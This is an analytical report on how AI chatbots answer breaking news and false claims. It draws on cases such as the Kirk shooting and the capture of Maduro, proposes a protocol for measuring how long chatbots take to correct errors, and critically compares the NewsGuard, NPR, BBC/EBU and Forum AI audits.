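Before the authorities had released the name of Charlie Kirk's killer, an account posing as a Fox television affiliate accused a Utah Democrat, Futurism reports, and Grok repeated the accusation. Grok cited "verified reports" from CNN, the New York Times and Fox News, but NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) points out that none of them had named the man. The accused man was a 77-year-old retired banker who had been in Toronto. CBS News counted ten Grok posts naming the wrong suspect before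 the authorities identified the real one.

Late Thursday evening, Google's AI Overview wrongly identified the last person to ask Kirk a question as the FBI's person of interest. By Friday morning, the false statement no longer appeared for the same search. A monitor that ran daily at noon would have missed the error.

People used some AI errors as evidence for further claims. Pro-Kremlin sources cited a Google summary as proof that Kirk had been on a Ukrainian list of enemies, although NewsGuard found no sign of him on it. Grok produced altered "enhancements" of the FBI's photographs, and a Utah sheriff's office reposted an AI-enhanced photo before noticing the problem. According to PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter*, people compared an altered image with the suspect's mugshot after the arrest and concluded that the authorities might have the wrong man.

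### The capture of Nicolás Maduro, January 2026

US forces attacked Venezuela at about 2 a.m. Caracas time on 3 January 2026 and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump announced the capture a few hours later. Nearly eight hours after the attack began, the magazine WIRED asked four free chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," while Claude and Gemini gave up-to-date answers, according to WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*.

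Reliable reports were plentiful by then. ChatGPT more likely answered without searching, as the title of the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) suggests. Two days later, Republic World (2026) found that Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture, while another chatbot, apparently ChatGPT, still rejected the premise. If that was ChatGPT, its error lasted at least two days, though two tests by different people can't show how it answered in between.

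The error also appears elsewhere on the web. *AI Chatbots and Real-Time News* (2026), a blog post about WIRED's test, describes the raid as a "fictional event". The AI Report's *AI Chatbots Show Mixed Accuracy on Breaking News Events* calls it a "fabricated scenario". A chatbot that searches for the raid could now find pages that appear to support ChatGPT's denial.

### A protocol for breaking stories

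These cases became known because journalists noticed bad answers. A monitor needs a rule for starting tests that doesn't depend on how the chatbots answer, or it will collect only failures. For example, a test could start whenever two international news agencies send an urgent alert about the same event, or when a fact-checking partner begins work on a rumour that has passed a set number of views. The people on duty should record every event that meets the rule, including those they have no time to test.

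They should write the questions within an hour and then keep the wording fixed. Six are enough for a ferry accident:

- Did a ferry sink off Cebu this morning?
- How many people have died?
- What caused the sinking?
- Did the crew abandon the passengers? (a circulating rumour)
- Why did the crew abandon the passengers? (the same rumour as a false premise)
- Who was the captain?

The first question has a clear answer from the start and would catch denials like the one ChatGPT gave about Venezuela. The monitor can add questions as new rumours appear, but it should analyse these questions separately because they have no answers from the early rounds.

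The rounds take place 1, 3, 6, 12, 24 and 72 hours after the first reliable report, and again after a week. They are closest together at the start, when the facts change fastest. The Journal, an Irish news site, cites an older estimate that correcting false information takes around 13 hours, which would fall between the fourth and fifth rounds. An extra round an hour after any important correction shows more precisely when it affected the chatbots' answers.

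In each round, the monitor submits every question to each chatbot five times, with search on and a new conversation each time. It also submits three control questions about a story whose facts are settled, such as a ferry accident from two months ago. The control questions are used to separate the effect of new reporting from a change in the chatbot or the monitor.

With four chatbots, this comes to 180 answers per round and 1,260 over the week. Checking only the central fact takes perhaps a minute per answer, or 21 hours in all. People should do the grading, because a judge model may have no record of which reports were available at which hour, and if it searches the web it can find the same rumours. The grading can wait until the following week, provided the graders don't see which chatbot or round an answer came from, but someone has to update the dated answer key at every round.

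### When "not yet known" is the right answer

If the key contains no reliable answer for that hour, the chatbot should say that the fact is not yet known. It should add what is known and who has confirmed it. In the Kirk case, the right answer to "Who shot Charlie Kirk?" changed every day:

| Date | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Wednesday, 10 September | The authorities have not named anyone |
| Thursday, 11 September | The FBI has released pictures of a person of interest but no name |
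| Friday, 12 September | The authorities have named Tyler Robinson as the suspect in custody |

Graders should mark an answer wrong if it still expresses doubt after reliable sources agree, as Grok's did when it called reports of Kirk's death "conflicting" after officials had confirmed it. They should also distinguish "I found no reports of this" from "this did not happen". At 2:30 a.m. in Caracas, a chatbot asked about Maduro could have honestly said it found no reports of the event, but denying the event would have been false.

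A 2025 test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism found them "generally bad at declining" questions they could not answer accurately, The Sun (Malaysia) reported. A monitor that counts every non-answer as a failure would reward guessing. But a chatbot that answered "not yet known" to every question would do well in the first hour. The monitor should therefore report separate scores for facts that were known and unknown at the time.

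### Time to correction

Time to correction is the time between the first reliable correction of a false claim and a chatbot's first lasting right answer. A chatbot's answer counts as right in a round if at least three of the five repeats are right. It counts as lasting if the next round is right too, so that one lucky round isn't mistaken for a correction.

Suppose the coastguard shows two hours after the first report that the ferry's crew stayed aboard. Chatbots A to E have all accepted the rumour at the three-hour round, and F has not:

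| Chatbot | 3 h | 6 h | 12 h | 24 h | 72 h | 1 week | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | 1–4 hours |
| B | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Right | 4–10 hours |
| C | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | 10–22 hours |
| D | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | 22–70 hours |
| E | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | More than 166 hours |
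| F | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | No error |

The times are ranges because nobody knows what the chatbots answered between rounds. Chatbot A, for example, was wrong one hour after the coastguard's statement and right four hours after it.

E's time is censored, meaning that its exact value is unknown but exceeds 166 hours. Leaving E out would give an average of at most 26.5 hours, based on the upper ends of the other four ranges. Treating 166 hours as E's actual time would raise that figure to 54.4 hours, but E might take a month. The median of the five times avoids this problem because it is C's time, 10–22 hours, however long E takes. F has no time to correction because it never accepted the rumour, and the monitor should report that share, one chatbot in six, separately.

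Some series end early, for example because a company blocks the monitor's account. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a trial, can include them:

S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

S(t) is the estimated share of errors still uncorrected at time t, dᵢ is the number corrected in round i, and nᵢ is the number the monitor was still following just before that round. Suppose a monitor has recorded ten errors over several events. Chatbots correct four of them by the six-hour round, which leaves 60%. The monitor then loses access to two of the remaining six. Chatbots correct two of the other four by 24 hours, so the estimate is 0.6 × (1 − 2/4), or 30%. Counting the two lost errors as uncorrected would give 40%, and leaving them out from the start would give 25%.

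The calculation assumes that the lost series would have resembled the others, which is doubtful if a company blocks accounts for asking about embarrassing subjects. The errors are also not independent, since five chatbots that relied on the same false article may all stop repeating the error when its publisher corrects it. Ten errors from one event are therefore much weaker evidence than ten from ten events, and a monitor may need a year or more of breaking stories to compare chatbots reliably.

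If a chatbot stops answering a question, a monitor should record a withdrawal, not a correction, and keep asking in case the answers return. The series is not censored, because the monitor can see that the answers stopped. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, no longer generates AI summaries for the failed queries that NPR sent to the company. Users no longer see the false statement, but they don't get a correct summary either.

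## What the recurring audits of false claims and news answers show

NewsGuard has tested chatbots on false news stories since July 2024. The BBC had journalists grade chatbots' answers about the news in December 2024, and did so again with 21 other public broadcasters in mid-2025. Forum AI published a much larger test in May 2026. Their most quoted findings are that chatbots repeat false claims 35% of the time, that 45% of their news answers have a significant problem, and that 90% of their answers about elections are flawed. These percentages measure different things, and alone they don't show whether chatbots are improving.

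### NewsGuard's false-claims monitor

For each round, NewsGuard takes ten false claims from its catalogue of stories spreading online about politics, health, international affairs and companies. It words each claim in three ways (neutral, false-premise and manipulative) and gives every chatbot all 30 prompts. One claim in August 2025 was that Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The Decoder reports that the story came from a Russian influence operation and that six of the ten chatbots repeated it as fact.

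NewsGuard's analysts grade each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. Under NewsGuard's published rules, an answer that repeats the false claim and only urges caution counts as misinformation. NewsGuard also publishes a "fail rate", which combines misinformation and non-responses. VOA, the US international broadcaster, mistakenly reported the 38.33% fail rate for September 2024 as the share of non-responses, which was actually 20.33%.

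In the first edition, NewsGuard (2024) counted 90 false answers, 88 non-responses and 122 debunks. The published rates since then vary widely:

| Round | False claim repeated | Non-response | Debunked |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% |
| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 54% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% |
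| March 2025 | 31% | 11% | 58% |
| April 2025 | 28% | 13% | 58% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | Over 28% | – | – |

The table leaves out the May 2025 edition because it had a special theme. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports a fail rate of 24% on claims from the Pravda network. The number of chatbots tested also changed, from ten in 2024 to eleven after NewsGuard added the Chinese model DeepSeek, then ten in August 2025 and eleven in 2026.

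By 2026 the monitor had become quarterly. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) gives the rate only as "more than 28%". The latest edition, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), has no rate on its public page, and the full report requires filling in a form. The page lists ChatGPT-5.2 as the version tested, as the January page did, although OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in April. NewsGuard either tested an old model or reused the old description, so readers cannot use the page to connect a change in the scores with a new model.

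### Did false answers double?

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares a false information rate of 18% in August 2024 with 35% in August 2025. Between July 2024 and July 2025, however, the rate fell from 30% to 20%. It then rose 15 points in one month, almost as much as the 17-point rise over the year in NewsGuard's headline comparison.

The rate of false answers averaged 27% over the eleven rounds up to August 2025, with a standard deviation of 7 points. With 300 independent answers per round, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only 2.6 points. If all of the observed spread is treated as noise, two rounds must differ by about 19 points to be significant at the 5% level, and August 2024 and August 2025 differ by 17. This test is strict, because some of the spread may come from real changes in the chatbots. A straight line fitted to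 the eleven rounds rises by five points a year, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −8 to +18 points. The series therefore does not establish that false answers doubled.

Much of the extra variation probably comes from the claims, which NewsGuard replaces in every round. If six of ten chatbots repeat a claim in all three wordings, that claim produces 18 false answers out of 300, or six percentage points. Three more claims of that kind in August 2025 than in August 2024 would account for the entire rise. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) explains monthly changes in the same way, suggesting that July's low rate may reflect fewer fast-moving stories, whereas in June events had moved faster than the fact checks.

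NewsGuard could compare claims from different rounds that were equally hard to check, judging difficulty by each claim's age and the number of reliable pages about it. Repeating the same ten claims would not solve the problem, because claims become easier to check once fact-checkers have debunked them.

The fall in non-responses is much clearer. They declined fairly steadily from about 30% of answers in the first two rounds to none in August 2025. On average, non-responses were 21 points lower in the three rounds from June to August 2025 than in the first three rounds in the table, while debunks were nearly 16 points higher and false answers nearly 6 points higher. Debunks therefore replaced almost three-quarters of the lost non-responses. The August-to-August comparison looks worse, with debunks up 14 points and false answers up 17.

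In the subtitle of its press release, NewsGuard (2025) writes that the average "fail rate" doubled, but it explains in the text that the broader fail rate, which includes non-responses, fell from 49% to 35%. Which measure matters more depends on the user. Fewer refusals harm someone who gets a false answer and would otherwise have looked elsewhere, but they help someone who gets a correct debunk.

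NewsGuard attributes the rise in false answers to web search, which made chatbots more likely to answer and exposed them to unreliable pages. This explanation is plausible and fits the decline in non-responses. But companies also replaced their models during the year, and NewsGuard changed the claims it tested, so these changes may also have contributed to the rise.

### Gemini's and Perplexity's scores

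NewsGuard named the chatbots for the first time in its August 2025 edition. The Decoder gives each chatbot's rate of false answers to two decimal places, and all the rates are multiples of one-thirtieth, as they would be if each chatbot got 30 prompts. On that basis, Perplexity's 46.67% is 14 false answers. Inflection's Pi gave 17, ChatGPT and Meta AI 12 each, Copilot and Mistral's Le Chat 11 each, Gemini 5 and Claude 3.

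Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* reports that Gemini's rate of false answers rose from 7% to 17% over the year, or from two answers in 30 to five. This is weak evidence that Gemini got worse. If the seven false answers had fallen at random among its 60 answers in the two rounds, a split at least that uneven would have occurred 42% of the time. The three answers about each claim are also related, which weakens the evidence further.

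Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024, so its false answers rose from 0 to 14. If all the answers were independent, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 60,000 times. Each claim has only three prompts, so the 14 false answers involve at least five of the ten claims. Even if the answers about each claim were always either all right or all wrong, going from none of ten claims to five of ten would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

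So luck is a poor explanation for Perplexity's result, although harder claims could still have contributed. Claude's rate stayed at 10% and Mistral's at 36.67%, so the claims probably didn't become much harder for every chatbot. Adding web search doesn't explain Perplexity's decline either, because Perplexity was already a search product in 2024. Euronews (2025) notes that NewsGuard's report offers little explanation for the decline.

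### NewsGuard's replies and its business

Critics have objected that NewsGuard uses loaded prompts and that others get different results when they repeat its tests. NewsGuard replies that an audit repeated weeks later should produce different answers, because by then reliable sources have debunked the claims, companies have updated their models, and the new tester may have a different subscription, location or chat history. This is a reasonable defence of a single audit. But if answers about a claim change that much within weeks, NewsGuard's own comparison of different claims a year apart is also unreliable.

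NewsGuard used to withhold the chatbots' names, saying that the weakness was common to the whole industry and that rankings would draw attention to the worst performer. When it published the names, its chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, said the stakes had "grown too high". The company added that its data, which covered a year for each chatbot, was now robust enough to draw conclusions. That may be true of the full year, but each chatbot's August rate comes from only 30 answers, so Perplexity's 14 false answers are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 30% to 64%. None of the ten companies answered NewsGuard's request for comment, according to Axios.

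NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells tests to AI companies and licenses the catalogue of claims used in the audit. It says its testing reduces failures by two-thirds or more. In June 2026 it launched a chatbot, NewsGuard AI, which answers only from news sites that the company rates as reliable. The television station KEYT reports that the chatbot costs $6 a month after a free period and that publishers receive half the revenue. In the launch announcement, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Steven Brill, described it as the opposite of existing chatbots "in every respect".

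NewsGuard writes on the product's page that more than a year of monthly reviews found leading models spreading false claims "on average 35% of the time". That figure is the ten chatbots' average for August 2025 alone, one of the worst months. The average over the eleven rounds from July 2024 to August 2025 was 27%, and the reported rate for January 2026 was more than 28%. The new chatbot also consults NewsGuard's catalogue of false claims when it answers, so it should do very well in any audit that takes its questions from the same catalogue.

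This interest is a reason to check the figures, but it does not show that the grading is biased. NewsGuard published the 20% rate for July 2025 and explained why it might be too flattering. It also helped run a test whose results were more favourable to its competitors.

### The test with NPR

In the July 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, six chatbots debunked the 15 false stories about three-quarters of the time, which NPR's headline called surprisingly good. Yet NewsGuard had recorded the same share, 75%, a year earlier. The difference from August 2025, when the share was 65%, is ten points. Several differences in design could account for this:

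| | NewsGuard's monitor | NPR and NewsGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Wordings | Neutral, false-premise, manipulative | Neutral, false-premise |
| Chatbots | Ten or eleven | The six most used in the US |
| Age of claims | Spreading that month | Up to about seven months |
| Subjects | Politics, health, world affairs, companies | Stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies |
| Answers with late caveats | Misinformation | "Muddled", which counts as a failure |

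Leaving out the manipulative requests could alone explain the gap. If chatbots gave false answers to 25% of neutral questions, 25% of false-premise questions and 50% of manipulative requests, their average under NewsGuard's method would be 33%. Without the manipulative requests, it would be 25%.

The choice of chatbots matters too, because NPR's six did not include Pi or Perplexity, the two that did worst in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit. Five of NPR's six gave 43 false answers in that audit. The sixth, Grok, and You.com's assistant must have given about 20 together, given the overall rate of 35%. If half of those were Grok's, the rate for NPR's six in that audit would have been 29%.

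The age of the stories probably helped too, because some had circulated since December 2025 and reliable sources had months to correct them. Grading is less likely to explain the gap, since a false answer with a weak caveat counts as a failure under both methods. The chatbots may also have improved, but comparing these two audits cannot establish that. NewsGuard could remove the first two differences by publishing rates for the same six chatbots and the two shared wordings.

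Google's spokesperson defended the "failed" answers as useful and also told NPR that the queries were "rare" and did not represent normal use. Their rarity is a fair objection to treating the results, or those of NewsGuard's monitor, as an error rate for news in general. It matters less for the test's purpose, which was to find out what happens when someone asks about state propaganda.

NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines, which NewsGuard's monitor doesn't do. It entered the same questions into four search engines and counted a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story. For this comparison, it counted a chatbot answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the story at all. The chatbots failed less often than the search results. AI summaries in search engines failed more often, though they varied greatly. Google's debunked most of the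 stories, while Bing's usually failed to debunk them and appeared for fewer than half of the queries.

Testing a chatbot with a single question may underestimate what a persistent user can find out. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look again at the evidence usually produces a better answer. Neither audit tests such follow-ups. NPR's questions were also all in English.

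### The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union

The broadcasters asked about ordinary news instead of false stories. In December 2024, the BBC collected answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Its journalists found significant issues in 51% of them, and it published the results in February 2025. For the second study, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) recruited 22 organisations from 18 countries, working in 14 languages. They collected answers in late May and early June 2025 and published the report that October.

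All the organisations used the same 30 core questions, chosen from ones their audiences had asked, and could add others about local subjects. Eighteen translated the core questions into their own languages. Each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources, such as "Use DW sources where possible." Journalists then graded the answers for accuracy, sourcing, separation of fact from opinion, editorialising and context. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports at least one significant issue in 45% of the 2,709 core answers, and 81% when minor issues are included.

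Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 34%. The difference came from sourcing, where 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant issue, while every other chatbot was below 25%. All four had significant accuracy issues at similar rates, between 18% and 22%.

The instruction to use a particular broadcaster probably affected these results. It helps test how chatbots treat public broadcasters' work, but few people begin a question that way. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked who the Pope was, Gemini wrongly named Francis, gave no link, and told the user to look on NOS's website. Without the instruction, Gemini would probably have been less likely to write about sources it had not cited.

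It is tempting to compare the 51% from the first study with the 45% from the second, but they come from different groups of organisations. The report therefore compares only the BBC's own answers in the two rounds:

| Significant issue | BBC, December 2024 | BBC, May–June 2025 | All 22 organisations, May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% | 45% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% | 20% |
| Context | 22% | 13% | 14% |
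| Answers graded | 362 | 237 | 2,709 |

Comparing the BBC's first round with the results from all 22 organisations would be misleading. As the table shows, it would understate the overall improvement as 6 points instead of 14 and overstate the improvement in accuracy as 11 points instead of 6.

If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the BBC's 14-point improvement would run from about 6 to 22 points. The true interval is wider because four chatbots answered each question, but the improvement is probably real. The six-point fall in accuracy problems could be due to chance.

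The two BBC rounds are not perfectly matched either. At least 117 of the second round's 237 answers came from questions the BBC added, since the core questions can account for at most 120. The BBC also switched from mostly paid versions of the chatbots to free ones. If paid versions are better, the true improvement was larger than 14 points.

The individual chatbots' results are consistent with the models they used. ChatGPT ran GPT-4o in both rounds, and its accuracy did not improve. GPT-4o is a general name, so OpenAI may have changed the exact version between rounds. Gemini, which was using 2.5 Flash by the second round, improved the most. The share of its answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, and the share with significant context problems fell from 36% to 5%.

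The fail rate in NewsGuard's audits also fell over the same months, from 62% in December 2024 to 40% in June 2025, though December was its worst month. The broadcasters also found that chatbots refused fewer questions, with refusals falling from 3% in the BBC's first round to 0.5% across all the organisations in the second. The results of both audits, which used different questions and graders, therefore show that the chatbots were answering more often and failing less often by mid-2025 than at the end of 2024.

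Future rounds will have the same problem with changing questions as NewsGuard's audits. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake and 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A round with more questions like the earthquake one would have worse results even if the chatbots hadn't changed.

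The broadcasters have an interest in the findings as well. They want AI companies to give publishers more control over their material and more prominent links, and the report warns that chatbots may be diverting readers from news sites. Journalists also graded how chatbots had treated their own organisations' reporting. They know that reporting best, but they may be stricter than ordinary readers about a misused quotation.

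### Why 90% of election answers failed NewsBench

Forum AI put 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for its NewsBench test. It found that 90% of answers about the US midterm elections were flawed. An answer counts as flawed if it contains a factual error, leans clearly towards one party or cites a foreign state-controlled outlet.

Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. At least 54% must therefore have failed only because of their political lean or sources. For example, when asked what form of government the United States has, Claude cited *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run tabloid, and such an answer counts as flawed even if every statement in it is correct.

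The 90% figure looks surprisingly high compared with the rates for the whole test. Across all subjects, almost a quarter of answers failed on neutrality and about 15% cited a state-controlled outlet. Even if no answer did both, that adds up to only about 40%, well short of 54%. Election answers must have failed in these ways much more often than answers about other subjects, unless the 90% includes other problems with sources. Bloomberg Law's wording, "source selection", is broad enough to cover such problems. More than 45% of all answers cited a commercial source, such as a retailer or an investment bank, and Forum AI considers this a risk but not automatically a fault.

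Neutrality is also harder to grade than a date or a number. Forum AI's judges imitate a bipartisan panel of experts, so the results depend on what that panel considers neutral. In the judges' grading, ChatGPT's failures leaned left 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's 5 times, while Grok's leaned right 4 times as often as left.

In one pair of prompts, Forum AI gave the chatbots the statements that voter ID laws "protect democracy" and that they "threaten democracy". ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it received, Grok took the right-wing position both times, and Claude and Gemini discussed both statements without endorsing either. Testing opposite wordings gives better evidence of bias than grading one answer, because the judge can see whether the chatbot treats the two sides alike.

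Some of the factual errors would matter to voters. Gemini wrote that Affordable Care Act health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65% to 67% in 2026, when the approved average increase was about 22%. A monitor meant to show how often chatbots mislead voters should report errors this large separately from small errors, political lean and weak sources. Otherwise, a company could greatly improve its score by blocking citations of *Global Times* while leaving the false premium figures uncorrected.

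### Comparing the audits

The audits disagree about which chatbots are best:

| Chatbot | False claims repeated, NewsGuard, August 2025 | Significant issues, EBU, May–June 2025 | Factual errors, Forum AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini | 17% | 76% | 25% |
| Claude | 10% | – | 41% |
| Copilot | 37% | 37% | – |
| Perplexity | 47% | 30% | – |

In NewsGuard's audit of ten chatbots, Gemini was second best at resisting false claims, but it was by far the worst of four in the broadcasters' study. Perplexity was second worst in NewsGuard's audit and best in the broadcasters'. The two audits took place less than three months apart, so new models are unlikely to explain the whole reversal. The broadcasters would mark down a chatbot that correctly rejected a Russian hoax but linked to the wrong page. Claude's and ChatGPT's reversals in Forum AI's test are harder to interpret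 because the models were newer.

AI Watchman and Full Fact also collect answers repeatedly, but for narrower purposes. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first in a series of reports from the charity's benchmark. The audits differ in ways that affect how far their figures can be compared:

| Run by | Frequency | Sample | Access | Grading | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, a company | Monthly from July 2024, quarterly in 2026 | 10 new claims, 3 wordings, 10 or 11 chatbots | Named chatbots | NewsGuard's analysts | Headline rates for most rounds; full reports through a form; prompts on request |
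| NPR and NewsGuard | July 2026 | 15 false stories, 2 wordings, 6 chatbots | Chatbots with web access, queried by hand | NPR, using NewsGuard's fact checks | Method and grading rule |
| BBC, then BBC and EBU | December 2024 and May–June 2025 | 362 answers, then 2,709 core answers | Mostly paid versions, then free ones | Broadcasters' journalists | Full report with method and detailed results |
| Forum AI, a company | May 2026, with continual updates planned | 3,136 prompts, 4 chatbots | Named chatbots that cite web sources | Judge models adjusted to match experts | Summary and white paper |
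| Full Fact, a charity | Before and after fact checks, since February 2026 | 5 models; total number of questions not given | APIs | Full Fact | List of major errors |
| AI Watchman, at the University of Pennsylvania | Every two weeks | 3,774 items, 3 models | APIs | Software that detects refusal phrases | Individual responses on a public website |
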